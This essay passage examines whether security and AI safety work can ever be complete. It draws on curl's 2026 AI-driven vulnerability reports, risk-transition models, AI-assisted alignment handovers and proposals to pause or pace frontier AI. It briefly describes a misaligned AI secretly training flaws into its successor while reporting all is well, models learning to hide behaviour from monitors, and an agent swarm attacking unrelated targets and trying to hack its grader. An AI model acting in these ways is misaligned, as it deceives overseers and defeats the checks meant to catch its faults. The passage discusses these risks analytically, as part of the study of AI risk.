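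Ozment and Schechter looked for this kind of decline in *Milk or Wine* (2006), a study of whether software security improves or worsens with age. They studied fifteen releases of OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers prioritise security, over seven and a half years. The developers kept adding code, so the population of faults was open. To get a closed population, Ozment and Schechter looked separately at the faults already present in the first release they studied. These made up 62 per cent of all the vulnerabilities reported during the period.

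The decline in reports of the old vulnerabilities was statistically significant but slow, and their median lifetime was at least 2.6 years. Reports can also decline because people are searching less, which is hard to rule out without a record of their effort.

If Mozilla's view is right, a sudden improvement in the tools should produce a surge in discoveries, followed by a decline. Suppose a program has 200 faults and r is 0.05 a year. Searchers find about 79 of them in ten years. New tools then raise r to 1, and searchers find 77 in the next year, followed by 28 and then 10. But tools that expose a much larger stock of faults would also produce a surge, and we can tell which has happened only from the number of faults found in the following years. Firefox's 271 fixes came from an initial evaluation, at the start of the surge.

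### The curl record up to the summer of 2026

The curl project has a longer public record of repeated AI searches. curl is a free program and code library for transferring data over the internet, with an estimated thirty billion installations. Its developers work out when each vulnerability entered the code. By October 2025 they had checked 809 possible faults reported by two AI tools, ZeroPath and Aisle, and about 15 per cent were real problems. In his weekly email of 17 October, curl's founder, Daniel Stenberg, said he thought the easy fixes were mostly done and he already saw "a diminishing return".

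The reports kept coming, and six months later Stenberg asked in *Approaching zero bugs?* how anyone would know that few bugs were left. He proposed checking how old vulnerabilities are when people find them. If tools can find almost everything, the old faults will soon be gone and only recent mistakes will turn up, so the age at discovery should fall towards zero, and the number of bug fixes should fall too. He saw no fall in either and concluded that curl was not close to zero bugs, though he called data from a single project very weak statistical evidence.

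The age of curl's vulnerabilities had barely changed for years. Stenberg (2025), in *more views on curl vulnerabilities*, put the average at about eight years and the median at about six, after several years near seven. Stenberg's weekly email of 8 May 2026 gave an average of eight years and a median of seven.

That month someone with access to Mythos scanned curl on the project's behalf. heise online's *Mythos finds a security vulnerability in curl* reports that the scan flagged five vulnerabilities, of which the developers confirmed one, at low severity. The scan may have found so little because earlier tools had already found most of what was there. Stenberg (2026) writes in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* that those tools had led to between 200 and 300 bug fixes over the previous eight to ten months.

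The June release made that explanation hard to believe. It fixed 18 vulnerabilities, a record for curl, bringing the total from 188 to 206. One of them had been in the code since March 2001. Stenberg reported in his weekly email of 26 June 2026 that the median age had dropped but was still over six years, and the average was still over eight. If all 18 had been new, an average of eight years would have dropped to about 7.3, so the batch must have included some very old faults. Stenberg was still convinced that the flood would end at some point, perhaps in six months, perhaps in four years.

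His test has two weaknesses. The figures cover every vulnerability in curl's history, so they respond slowly to new finds. The age can also fall simply because developers start adding faults faster. The method of *Milk or Wine* avoids both problems. curl's developers could count only the faults that entered the code before a fixed date, such as January 2020, and check whether discoveries of those faults become rarer.

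### Two empty lists, and what came after them

The curl developers were exhausted by the summer and accepted no vulnerability reports in July (Stenberg 2026, *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*, and neighbouring posts on his blog). They expected a backlog when they reopened in August 2026, but Stenberg's weekly emails that month recorded seven reports in the first week, of which the team had confirmed one, and no confirmed vulnerabilities in the second.

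On 24 August Stenberg announced that only three vulnerabilities were awaiting the next release. He wrote that Mythos could find no more and that Codex Security, a tool from OpenAI, showed an empty list. Fort (2026), in *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero*, quotes the post and describes how Aisle then ran its own AI system on curl and submitted 29 reports. Within days the curl team had accepted six as vulnerabilities, all of low severity. (A CVE is an entry in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities.)

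Fort works for Aisle, which sells the tool, and so has an interest in the comparison, but the project's own records support the main facts. Stenberg (2026) lists the same six vulnerabilities in curl's security announcement of 2 September. In his weekly email of 5 September 2026, Stenberg adds that a long queue of reports remained, most of them from Aisle, and that the team already knew some were real.

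Stenberg's *curl 8.23.0* reports that the next release, in October, fixed 24 vulnerabilities. Twenty-three were less serious, but one was among the worst in curl for a long time. A researcher at Anthropic found that one with the company's new scanning service and reported it on 15 September, about three weeks after Anthropic's own model had found nothing.

So an empty list means only that a particular tool, as people ran it on a particular day, found no faults. A second empty list adds little if both tools miss the same kinds of faults. Fort attributes Aisle's success more to the system built around the model than to the model itself. If that is right, searches can get much better even without a new generation of models, so when the strongest available model finds nothing, developers cannot conclude that the search is finished.

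In November Anthropic's service sent the project 45 claimed vulnerabilities at once. Stenberg explains in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that the developers confirmed five, all of low severity. They classed 36 as ordinary bugs and three as not bugs. The last was completely wrong, because its suggested fix would have created the vulnerability it warned about. The result could suggest that serious faults are getting scarce, but 41 of the 45 reports identified something to fix, so the scanner had not run out of faults in general.

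The table covers the four releases from April to October. The June figures for days and bug fixes are calculated from curl's running totals.

| Release | Days since the previous release | Vulnerabilities fixed | Bug fixes | Bug fixes per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | 49 | 8 | 282 | 5.8 |
| June 2026 | 56 | 18 | 265 | 4.7 |
| September 2026 | 70 | 9 | 302 | 4.3 |
| October 2026 | 42 | 24 | 281 | 6.7 |

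The dip in September partly reflects the July pause. The four releases include fixes for 59 vulnerabilities, a quarter of the 239 that curl has fixed in its whole history. In April, Stenberg expected closer to 50 vulnerabilities for all of 2026, but the developers had confirmed 81 by November. As of mid-2025, the record for a full year was 24, set in 2016.

The age measure had hardly changed by 3 July 2026, when Stenberg's weekly email again gave an average of over eight years and a median of over six. In October, after the two empty lists and the discoveries that followed, Stenberg (2026) still told his audience in *High volume AI vulnerability reports* only that the wave would probably slow down eventually. Nothing in the curl record yet resembles the fall that a depleted stock would produce, although less than a year of intense searching is a short time in which to see one.

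### Why the counts are rising

The number of vulnerabilities disclosed worldwide in 2026 passed 100,000. A total like this can rise because better tools find old faults, developers write new code with new faults, or people apply the word "vulnerability" more loosely. Of these, only the new faults make software less safe, and better detection makes it safer if developers fix the faults they find.

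| Explanation | Age of the faults found | New tool used on an old release | Reports judged by an old standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better detection | High at first, then falling | Many new finds | Count still rises |
| New code | Low | Few new finds | Count still rises |
| Looser definitions | No clear change | More finds, mostly trivial | Count stays flat |

The test in the third column would be the most direct. Developers could keep one old release unchanged, run each new generation of tools on it, and record how many previously unknown faults each generation finds. Later fixes and additions would not affect the result. Developers would need to hold computing time and human effort roughly constant, or at least record them, because a tool can find more faults by running longer.

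The ages of curl's vulnerabilities suggest that the 2026 surge came mainly from better detection. A typical vulnerability has been in the code for years, and Stenberg stresses that the faults behind the surge already existed. New code also contributes, but its share is hard to measure so soon. Stenberg notes that the newest releases always look clean because people have had little time to find faults in them. A count of known faults by release date therefore makes recent code look safer than it is.

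AI tools try combinations of settings that no user is likely to choose, and they tend to report every oddity as a security problem. Stenberg describes the ways of combining curl's options as "almost infinite". That need not mean infinitely many faults, since one correction can cover many combinations, but it does give people endless material for reports. His team has responded by raising its bar for a low-severity vulnerability, so some of the 36 "just bugs" in November might have counted as vulnerabilities a year earlier. curl's count has risen despite this stricter standard.

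In November, curl recorded five vulnerabilities, but a project that accepted the scanner's labels would have recorded 45 from the same evidence. The worldwide total combines such decisions from a great many projects. Without a common standard for what counts as a vulnerability and the date each fault entered the code, a total of 100,000 cannot show whether the supply of old faults is growing or shrinking.

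### From finding faults to removing them

Cheap discovery helps defenders only if they can process the findings. Stenberg cites an example from the company Contrast Security, in which an AI scan of a program with 1.8 million lines cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. Checking them at half an hour each would cost $128,000 in labour, before any fixing. At curl, assessing a report takes hours to days, while the fix is usually quick once the team has confirmed the problem. Users then have to install the new version, which takes longer still, and attackers with the same tools can exploit the delay.

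Fixes can also introduce faults. If each one introduces q new faults on average, clearing a stock of N takes

total fixes = N / (1 − q)

as long as q is below 1. If one fix in ten creates a new fault, clearing 1,000 takes about 1,111 fixes. Faulty repairs therefore slow the work down but do not make it endless.

New features, by contrast, keep arriving for as long as people develop the program. Stenberg describes the ideal as a project with no bugs left, in which tools detect any new one almost as soon as a developer adds it. If developers add 20 vulnerabilities a year and each survives for eight years on average, about 160 are present at any time. Finding and fixing each one within a month on average would leave fewer than two. The program would then be far safer than today's, but only for as long as people kept running the tools and acting on the results.

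Developers can also remove faults without finding them. When they delete a feature, they delete every fault in it, known or unknown. curl has recently dropped several old protocols and plans to drop more. Developers can also use a programming language that prevents mistakes in handling memory. Mozilla has led the adoption of one such language, Rust, but says that Rust addresses only certain, very common classes of vulnerability and that rewriting decades of older code would mean stopping all other work.

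Stenberg estimates that a memory-safe language would most likely have prevented 14 of curl's 81 vulnerabilities in 2026, or 17 per cent. He opposes a rewrite, partly because it would introduce new problems. Two unofficial Rust versions of curl appeared in the autumn. AI agents produced one of them in just over three weeks, during which the original project merged about 200 bug fixes that the copy lacked. But the 17 per cent figure understates how much such a language could improve safety, because October's high-severity fault was a memory mistake that it would probably have prevented.

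## The case that AI danger ends with a transition

Mozilla expects to finish by finding every fault in a program that people can understand. A different argument is that AI safety can be finished even if nobody ever lists all the hazards of AI. On this view, most of the danger comes from one transition, the arrival of superintelligence (AI far more capable than people at nearly everything). If humanity gets through it safely, most of the danger will have passed, even if many hazards remain uncounted.

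### Danger from waiting and danger from moving

The argument starts from a distinction that the philosopher Nick Bostrom drew in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). A state risk is danger that grows the longer a given condition lasts. A step risk comes from making a change, such as moving to a more capable AI, and ends once the change is complete. EA Forum's *State vs. step risk*, a reference entry on a site for effective altruists, gives asteroids as an example of state risk. If nobody can deflect them, one of a certain size is more likely to hit the Earth by 2030 than by 2029. AI is perhaps the clearest case of step risk.

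Each further year in a dangerous state adds danger, which is a reason to leave it soon. But the total danger of a step does not generally depend on how long the step takes, so postponing it is harmless in itself, and useful if people spend the time preparing.

Natural state risks are small. The economists Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite an estimate that natural catastrophes have less than a 1 in 870,000 chance of ending humanity in any year. At that rate, waiting a thousand years would add about a 0.1 per cent chance of extinction. Nuclear weapons and engineered diseases add more, but *Superintelligence 27*, a reader's guide to Bostrom's book, reports that he still judged the state risks of a world without advanced AI to be low compared with the step risk from AI. This was a large part of why he regretted fast progress in computer hardware.

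In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal. He considers only the interests of people now alive, and finds that even a high probability of catastrophe is often worth accepting. Waiting carries a large state risk for them, because they will die of something else in the meantime. Whether AI should come sooner or later therefore depends on whose risks are counted, even if everyone agrees that its arrival is a step risk.

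### What lasting safety would require

A transition is worth making only if it leads somewhere safer. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord called such a destination existential security, "a place where existential risk is low and stays low". He defines an existential risk as one that threatens to destroy humanity's long-term potential through extinction, an unrecoverable collapse or an unrecoverable dystopia.

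The risk does not have to reach zero, but a low and steady risk is usually not enough. In an example that *What is existential security* quotes from the book, humanity cuts the risk to 1 per cent a century and holds it there. It would then last another 100 centuries on average. If the risk instead falls by a tenth each century, the chance of surviving every century to come is

(1 − 0.01) × (1 − 0.009) × (1 − 0.0081) × … ≈ 90.5 per cent

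The falling risks (1 per cent, 0.9, 0.81 and so on) never add up to more than 10 per cent, while a constant 1 per cent adds up without limit. Ord describes the total as a budget that humanity has to spread over its whole future. *What is existential security* adds that a constant risk would suffice if it were tiny enough. At 1 in 100 trillion a year, the risk would total about 1 per cent over a trillion years.

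Ord offers two reasons why the risk might keep falling without ever greater effort. Some measures, such as institutions that investigate and manage these risks, protect many centuries at once. The number of new man-made risks may also be limited, for instance because technology reaches a ceiling. The open population of hazards would then eventually close by itself, though Ord presents this only as a possibility. His argument does not require it to close soon, because he thinks humanity can be secure without foreseeing every future risk if it reliably manages or avoids new ones from the moment they appear.

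### Handing the safety work to AI

The obvious difficulty with the transition is that people would have to make something more capable than themselves safe. The usual proposal is to do this in steps. Researchers would align one generation of AI (get it to pursue the goals they intend) well enough to trust it with the safety research for the next. The next generation would be only somewhat more capable, and once aligned it would do the same for its successor. To begin, researchers would need only a method that works on the next system, rather than one that works on superintelligence.

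Using AI for safety research could let the search for hazards keep up with new ones, but only if AI can do useful safety research before it becomes too dangerous to trust with that work.

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a "Superalignment" team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work on aligning superintelligence. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI launches new team to tackle superintelligence alignment*, the company gave the team four years to solve the core technical problems and 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by then. The team was to build the first automated alignment researcher with roughly human abilities, then use large amounts of computing power to align superintelligence step by step.

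The team lasted less than a year. In May 2024 both leaders left OpenAI, Leike complaining publicly that safety had come second to products, and the company dissolved the team and moved its work to other groups. The four years end in July 2027, and as of December 2026 nobody has announced a solution. The episode shows that a completion date for a safety goal depends on a company's priorities staying the same for years. It is poor evidence on whether handing over safety research can work, because the team was dissolved before it could try.

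Google DeepMind commits to less in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025). Shah and colleagues consider it plausible that powerful AI will exist by 2030 and will then speed up AI research so much that people have very little time to react to problems. In that case, their approach "may involve AI taking on more tasks involved in AI safety". They think developers could adapt the approach to produce an AI safety researcher, though they did not design it mainly for that. They also expect to need AI's help with supervision, which gets harder as the gap in ability between a system and its supervisors widens.

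The DeepMind plan assumes what Shah and colleagues call approximate continuity, meaning that general capabilities will not jump suddenly while inputs such as computing power rise gradually. If this holds, developers can test their methods at each stage and catch assumptions that fail. The plan covers the capabilities that might plausibly appear over the next several increases in scale. Shah and colleagues leave anything more powerful for later, along with goal drift (a system's goals changing over time) and the new risks of superintelligence, and they don't claim to know how the last stage will go.

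### Adding up the two kinds of danger

How fast to take the steps depends on how much of the danger comes from the passage of time and how much from progress. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) separates the two mathematically. It starts from the hazard rate, the chance per year of a catastrophe that ends civilization, given that none has happened yet. Adding up the hazard rate over all future years gives the cumulative risk, X, and the chance of never having such a catastrophe is e^(−X).

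Suppose first that the hazard depends only on the level of technology, A. If technology advances at speed v, the time spent at each level is proportional to 1/v, so

X = ∫ (hazard at level A) / v dA

Moving faster makes X smaller because civilization spends less time at each dangerous level. In one of their simulations, the hazard is 0.1 per cent a year and grows by 2 per cent a year. Suddenly skipping ten years of this raises the chance of long-term survival from about 65 per cent to 65.7 per cent.

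If the danger comes from progress itself, the result depends on how the hazard responds to speed. Trammell and Aschenbrenner let the hazard vary with v^ζ. Dividing by v as before leaves v^(ζ−1), so speed cancels out when ζ is 1. This case is pure step risk, where each advance is equally dangerous whenever it comes. If ζ is above 1, faster progress makes each advance more dangerous.

This example, which uses invented numbers, combines the two kinds of danger. It assumes that five more generations of AI lead to a safe end state, that living with AI on the way carries a hazard of 1 per cent a year, and that each new generation adds 2 per cent if it arrives a year after the last. In the third and fourth columns, speed doesn't affect the danger each generation adds. In the last two, a generation that arrives in half the time adds twice the danger, which corresponds to a ζ of 2.

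| Years per generation | State hazard | Step hazard, fixed | Chance of catastrophe | Step hazard, rising with speed | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.5% | 10% | 11.8% | 20% | 20.1% |
| 1 | 5% | 10% | 13.9% | 10% | 13.9% |
| 2 | 10% | 10% | 18.1% | 5% | 13.9% |
| 4 | 20% | 10% | 25.9% | 2.5% | 20.1% |

With fixed steps, going faster is always safer, but when haste adds danger, the safest pace is about 17 months per generation, and going much faster or slower is more dangerous.

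The newer version of the paper gives this second case more weight. It accepts that the safest growth rate may be finite, but says the rate stays above zero as long as there is any state risk (quoted in 2PM's *Strategy*, 2026, a post on a business blog). Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude in their abstract that the safest rate "may easily be high". In the example, anyone who stopped for good partway would still face a 1 per cent risk each year, and after 15 years would have taken on as much hazard as the whole journey at one year per generation.

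The result that speed reduces state risk assumes that everything that affects the hazard speeds up together, including safety measures, so it does not by itself support building more capable AI as fast as possible. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a counterexample in which safety measures improve on a fixed timetable, cutting the hazard in proportion to 1/(1 + t)², while dangerous technology grows as (1 + t)^k. If k is 0.5, the cumulative risk adds up to 2. If k is 1.5, it grows without limit and catastrophe is certain. Faster AI with safety research at its old pace looks much more like this example than like a balanced acceleration. The argument for speed therefore depends on the handover working, since that would make safety research accelerate too.

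### Whether a dangerous period would end

All of this supposes that there is a safe state to reach. The astronomer Carl Sagan wrote of a "time of perils" that some civilizations survive and others do not, and many people who think existential risk is high today also think it will soon fall. The philosopher David Thorstad doubts it. In *High risk, low reward* (2023), he shows that the idea rests on strong assumptions. The period must be short, because at a risk of 20 per cent a century, the chance of survival is 64 per cent over two centuries, 11 per cent over ten and about 1 in 70,000 over fifty. The risk afterwards must also be very low. If the perilous period lasts two centuries, Thorstad calculates that cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 16 centuries of human life when the later risk is 0.1 per cent a century, but only 1.6 when it is 1 per cent.

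His main objection is that the usual reason for thinking the risk is high now is also a reason to expect it to stay high. People worry because new technologies have unprecedented power to destroy, and future technologies will be even more powerful. This is the open-population argument applied to technology as a whole.

Something has to bring the risk down, and Sagan and Ord hope greater wisdom will. Thorstad finds this thin on detail. One of the virtues Ord has in mind is unity between nations. China and India each already have more than 15 per cent of the world's people, so uniting the world would increase the number of people either country cares about less than sevenfold. For a country with 5 per cent, the number would rise twentyfold. That might make the country take existential risk twenty times as seriously, but the risk needs to fall by a much larger factor.

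The economic answer is better developed. As people grow richer, extra consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more, so they spend more on safety. The hazard rises at first and then falls, a pattern Trammell and Aschenbrenner call an existential risk Kuznets curve, after a similar claim about pollution. Thorstad considers an earlier model of Aschenbrenner's among the best arguments for a time of perils, but objects that the danger in it comes from consumption, while most people who worry about these risks think it comes from technology. He adds that countries tend to spend too little on safety that benefits everyone, and that safety technology can itself be dangerous, since the means to push an asteroid away from the Earth could also be used to push one towards it.

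Trammell and Aschenbrenner reply that their current model survives his criticism. In it, advancing technology raises the hazard directly, and the curve still turns down if people value safety enough. This answers the objection about consumption but not the one about governments, because the model assumes optimal policy. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that bad enough policy could overturn the result.

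AI might itself end the perilous period, a possibility Thorstad sets aside in a footnote as too large a subject for his paper. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, an effective altruism forum post that critiques his work, takes it up. Economists often assume a constant yearly chance of extinction. At 0.1 per cent, the figure in a well-known British review of climate economics, humanity has less than one chance in 22,000 of surviving 10,000 years. The post argues that a constant rate treats superintelligence, like nuclear war, as a danger that recurs every year, when humanity may face it only once. A benign superintelligence with a permanent advantage over all rivals might then suppress the other dangers as well.

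Perhaps the proposed guardian could end the danger. But the critic puts only a 5 to 10 per cent probability on anything securing humanity's long-term survival, and called this a subjective judgement when a reader asked why the figure wasn't 0.5 or 50. That probability may be high enough to make the work worth doing, but it is far too low to justify expecting the danger to end. The guardian also raises the stakes of the transition, because a superintelligence that was almost benign and could never be displaced might bring about an unrecoverable dystopia, which Ord counts as an existential catastrophe.

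### Danger that stays after the step

*Extinction risk and longtermism* concedes that without such a permanent advantage, some risk might persist after the transition. How much risk persists depends on the kind of harm. Shah and colleagues distinguish misalignment, where an AI system knowingly acts against its developer's intentions, from misuse, where a person uses it to do harm. Misalignment fits the idea of a step fairly well, because it might end if developers succeed in building systems that reliably have the intended goals.

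Misuse, by contrast, would remain a danger even with perfect alignment, because some people will always want to do harm. Shah and colleagues propose defences that include monitoring users, restricting access to dangerous capabilities and protecting models from theft, all of which developers have to maintain. Perfect alignment would also leave some harms that arise from the way many people, companies and AI systems interact, with no single one at fault. Shah and colleagues leave these harms out of their plan because addressing them often requires new norms or institutions.

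How much this matters depends on the size of the remaining hazard. If the end state in the earlier example carried a hazard of 0.1 per cent a year, it would take 150 years to match the hazard of the whole five-generation transition, so the transition would still be by far the greater danger for people now alive. Over a thousand years, though, the remaining hazard alone would bring a 63 per cent chance of catastrophe. Defenders of the transition view can answer that aligned superintelligent systems would guard against catastrophe better than people do and would keep reducing the hazard, which is plausible if the handovers have gone well.

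### Errors that pass down the chain

In a chain of handovers, the system that checks the next generation may have the fault it should be looking for, a weakness that ordinary testing doesn't have. A misaligned AI researcher could overlook a flaw in its successor, or deliberately train the flaw in and report that all is well, and every later system would then descend from a flawed one.

Small chances of error add up over many handovers, as they do over the repeated upgrades that Sun and colleagues propose, unless something removes the flaws. Suppose each handover has a 1 per cent chance of introducing a flaw, but an outside check at each one catches and repairs an inherited flaw half the time. The chance that the current system is flawed then never rises above about

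0.01 / (0.01 + 0.5) ≈ 2 per cent

Correcting old errors does far more good here than modestly reducing new ones. Shah and colleagues propose a defence of this sort, in which developers would try to align a model but also treat it like an untrusted employee, limiting its access and monitoring what it does, so that it could do little damage even if misaligned. They caution against training the model on the monitor's verdicts, since it might learn to hide bad behaviour instead of stopping it.

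But outside checks probably get weaker along the chain, as the systems pull further ahead of the people watching them. If the repair rate drops from 50 per cent to 5, the chance of a flaw climbs towards 17 per cent, just as the systems become powerful enough for a flaw to be disastrous. Smaller steps would keep each gap manageable but require more handovers. Ten small steps are safer than one large step only if each carries less than about a tenth of the danger, which depends largely on how well methods that worked on one generation work on the next.

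### How anyone would know it was over

There is no agreed test for the end of the AI transition, whereas astronomers can say what would count as finding 90 per cent of the large asteroids. The transition might end when superintelligence arrives, when one benign system has a secure lead, or when technology stops producing new dangers, and these points could be centuries apart. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) ends the dangerous period in its model when AI outperforms top human experts at virtually every mental task. An economist can simply choose such an end point for a model, but real developers would have to recognise the end from evidence.

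OpenAI's 2023 announcement proposed that a solution should come with evidence and arguments that convince other researchers. That standard is sensible for the first handover. Later, though, AI systems would produce much of the evidence, and the most important evidence would be the hardest for people to check.

A period without catastrophe would not show that the danger had ended, either. If the remaining hazard were 0.1 per cent a year, the chance of a century without catastrophe would be 90 per cent. It would take about 3,000 years of survival to rule out a hazard that high with 95 per cent confidence on that evidence alone. To be that confident sooner, people would have to understand how the systems work and why they would stay safe. Until they do, declaring the transition over would itself be dangerous, because it would encourage them to drop the monitoring and access limits that contain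 mistakes nobody has noticed.

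## Whether a pause, a limit or a slowdown would fix the population

If nobody can tell when the AI transition is over, a more cautious course would be to stop partway, at a level of capability that people can manage. People who favour stopping can accept that the population of failure modes is open today, because they propose to close it by halting the capability gains that add to it. A company could pause, governments could agree on a limit, or progress could stall without anyone choosing it.

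People have called for pauses in AI development since at least 2023. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported in June that Anthropic wanted a globally coordinated agreement to pause or slow the development of frontier models. In July, according to the American think tank IFP, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing, which is milder than pausing, as moderating when developers build AI above a given capability level.

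### The case for stopping the arrivals

In the earlier example with a constant 100 new hazards a year, searchers find the remaining ones at a rate of 0.5 a year, and about 200 are always undiscovered. If the arrivals stopped, the number undiscovered after t years would be

U = 200 × e^(−0.5t)

That leaves 121 after one year, 16 after five and about one after ten and a half. The search could then be finished in much the same sense as an asteroid survey. A pause might also free people and computing power for the search, and doubling the rate of discovery would halve the time.

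In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, says he believes that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. The usual objection to a slowdown was that researchers would have nothing useful to do with the extra time. Amodei thinks this was right in 2023, when models could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so studying their alignment was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks the objection is wrong now because current models are an almost endless source of insight.

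Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, wants to slow AI development but calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano wants a pause until alignment and security are in a much better state. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, also wants to pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate an international slowdown. Writing for the group, Lifland (2026) argues in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that making the risk very small would take many years.

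In the example, which uses invented numbers, a complete two-year stop would leave 74 of the 200 hazards undiscovered. This shows why a pause of a year or two could be well worth having and still be far too short to find every hazard.

### What a limit on capability would leave growing

The example is also too optimistic in assuming that new hazards stop arriving when capability stops rising. People would keep finding new things to do with the models they already had.

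If new models were restricted, people would get more out of each existing one. Reasoning training takes little compute compared with pretraining, as Epoch AI's estimate for o1-high suggests, so a ban on new pretraining runs alone could leave plenty of room for gains. Better systems around a model can also improve its results, as they seem to have done in Aisle's search of curl. Repeated attempts help too. If a model succeeds at a dangerous task once in 20 attempts, and its user can recognise a success, 60 attempts give a 95 per cent chance of at least one.

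If nobody trains the model further, these gains should level off. Another 60 attempts would raise the chance only from 95 to 99.8 per cent, and each improvement in prompting leaves less to gain from the next. But if a limit allows further training, the model is not really fixed, and elicitation can continue for much longer.

The number of people limits the number of users, but the number of uses has no obvious limit. If the office in the earlier example keeps the same 10 models and doubles its tools, it has 12,000 combinations to test instead of 6,000. Supporters of pacing mostly welcome this growth. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Mowshowitz quotes a commenter who describes almost everyone who signed the July letter as wanting better chatbots, medicine and science, but not superintelligence in 2027.

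A pause could speed up the spread of existing models. Gan considers a pause in which a company gives all its computing power to customers. In his scenario, customers normally get 45 per cent, and the total doubles every six months. After a year, customers would have almost nine times as much computing power as before the pause.

More computing power also means more AI agents running at once, and agents can fail together in ways they would not alone. Amodei describes a 2026 incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, in which a swarm of agents attacked targets unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves for the group and tried to hack their grader. Ten agents can form 45 pairs, and 40 agents can form 780. Most pairs will add nothing new, so the number of distinct failure modes may level off long before the number of agents does, but finding those failure modes takes time. *Delaying Internal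 Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) lists swarm behaviour, long tasks and memory among the sources of problems that short tests tend to miss.

Weaker developers would meanwhile catch up. The AI Futures Project estimates that the leading country is four to eight months ahead of its closest rival, which would need about a year to draw level if the leader stopped. A pause by one country would therefore stop the most advanced models from improving for only about a year. If a limit bound everyone, weaker developers could catch up only to that limit, but more developers would then have models at that level, each with its own faults and safeguards.

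A limit on compute would also have to be tightened repeatedly, because each year researchers find ways to train more capable models with the same number of operations. If developers stop training while this research continues, the unused improvements accumulate into what annawang calls an algorithmic overhang, and the first model trained after the pause may be a much bigger jump in capability than usual.

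So a limit on capability would probably slow the arrival of hazards without stopping it. If it cut arrivals from 100 a year to 20, the number of undiscovered hazards in the example would settle at 40 instead of 200. That would be a large gain in safety, but the population would still be open.

### Anthropic's six-week delay

On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, reproduces his explanation. Anthropic had decided that the next generation required a higher standard of security and alignment, so it wanted to improve the model's alignment and the protection of its weights, the learned numbers a thief would need to run it. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision, and he called six weeks "very substantial"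 because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

The AI Futures Project's modelling suggests that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, which Lifland thinks is a slight underestimate. The figure is so small because research and development did not stop. During the six weeks, Anthropic's researchers can keep improving their methods and the company's existing models, and a later run can use what they learn.

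Both assessments can be right. Amodei compares the delay with Anthropic's lead over its competitors, and six weeks is a large part of a lead of a few months. Lifland estimates when dangerous capabilities will arrive, which depends much more on the research than on when one training run starts. At 100 new hazards a year, a postponement of two or three days would hold back less than one hazard.

The work done during the delay may do more good than the delay itself. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Anthropic is moving more than 100 technical employees from advancing the frontier to projects that include alignment. That could speed up the search for hazards even if new ones arrive almost as fast as before. But one commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether the delay was just the normal gap between training runs, and outsiders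 cannot rule this out from the dates alone.

Anthropic also promised not to use a new frontier model for capabilities research during the first 14 days after training it. Lifland estimates that this rule, if Anthropic kept to it throughout the period of rapid progress, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and of nearly all white-collar work by about four. The rule delays progress more than the six-week postponement because it applies to each new model.

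Amodei proposes that governments require a longer wait, of 60 to 90 days at first. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's model and finds that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months. Researchers would keep using the best model in use, which is only slightly behind the new one. Gould and Bostock conclude that Amodei's proposals would not gain the year or two he hopes for. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compares AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, where slowing down is not enough and the driver has to stop.

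### A ceiling on danger and a deadline on delay

How much time would be enough depends on how quickly safety research reduces danger. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, made this the central unknown of his November 2026 model. It covers the period from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that outperforms top experts at virtually every mental task. A company divides its computing power among customers, capability research and safety research. Safety research adds to a stock of knowledge, S, which lowers the danger of every later model:

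hazard per month = (state hazard + step hazard) × e^(−S)

The state hazard comes from running the current model, and the step hazard comes from advancing to a stronger one. Adding ln 2 (about 0.69) to S halves both hazards.

A regulator wants to make two promises. The hazard of catastrophe will stay below a monthly ceiling, and no level of capability will arrive more than 12 months late, since a rival might otherwise overtake. Gan works out whether both can be kept:

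1. Without any safety knowledge, the final model would have a state hazard of 2.82 a month. (A hazard is a rate, so it can be greater than 1.)
2. The ceiling is 0.0492 a month, so safety knowledge has to cut the hazard about 57-fold, which takes 5.8 halvings.
3. If the company spends all its computing power on safety research, each halving takes 2.9 months, and the whole reduction takes about 17 months.
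4. Development takes 18 months at full speed, and the deadline allows 12 more, so 30 months are available.

Seventeen months fit into 30 with room to spare. But if safety research were less than 57 per cent as productive as the scenario assumes, even 30 months would be too short, and no plan could keep both promises. (The two 57s are a coincidence.)

This is a minimum, because a company that spends everything on safety research never builds the final model. Gan therefore examines a plan in which the company spends the first 12 months entirely on safety research and then follows its original development schedule a year late, which leaves customers with nothing for 30 months. The company's computing power has quadrupled by the time development starts, so development needs only an eighth of the total instead of half, and safety research gets the rest. The company keeps both promises if safety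 research is at least 69 per cent as productive as assumed. At exactly that productivity, the chance of catastrophe is 8 per cent, compared with 75 per cent in the full-speed scenario.

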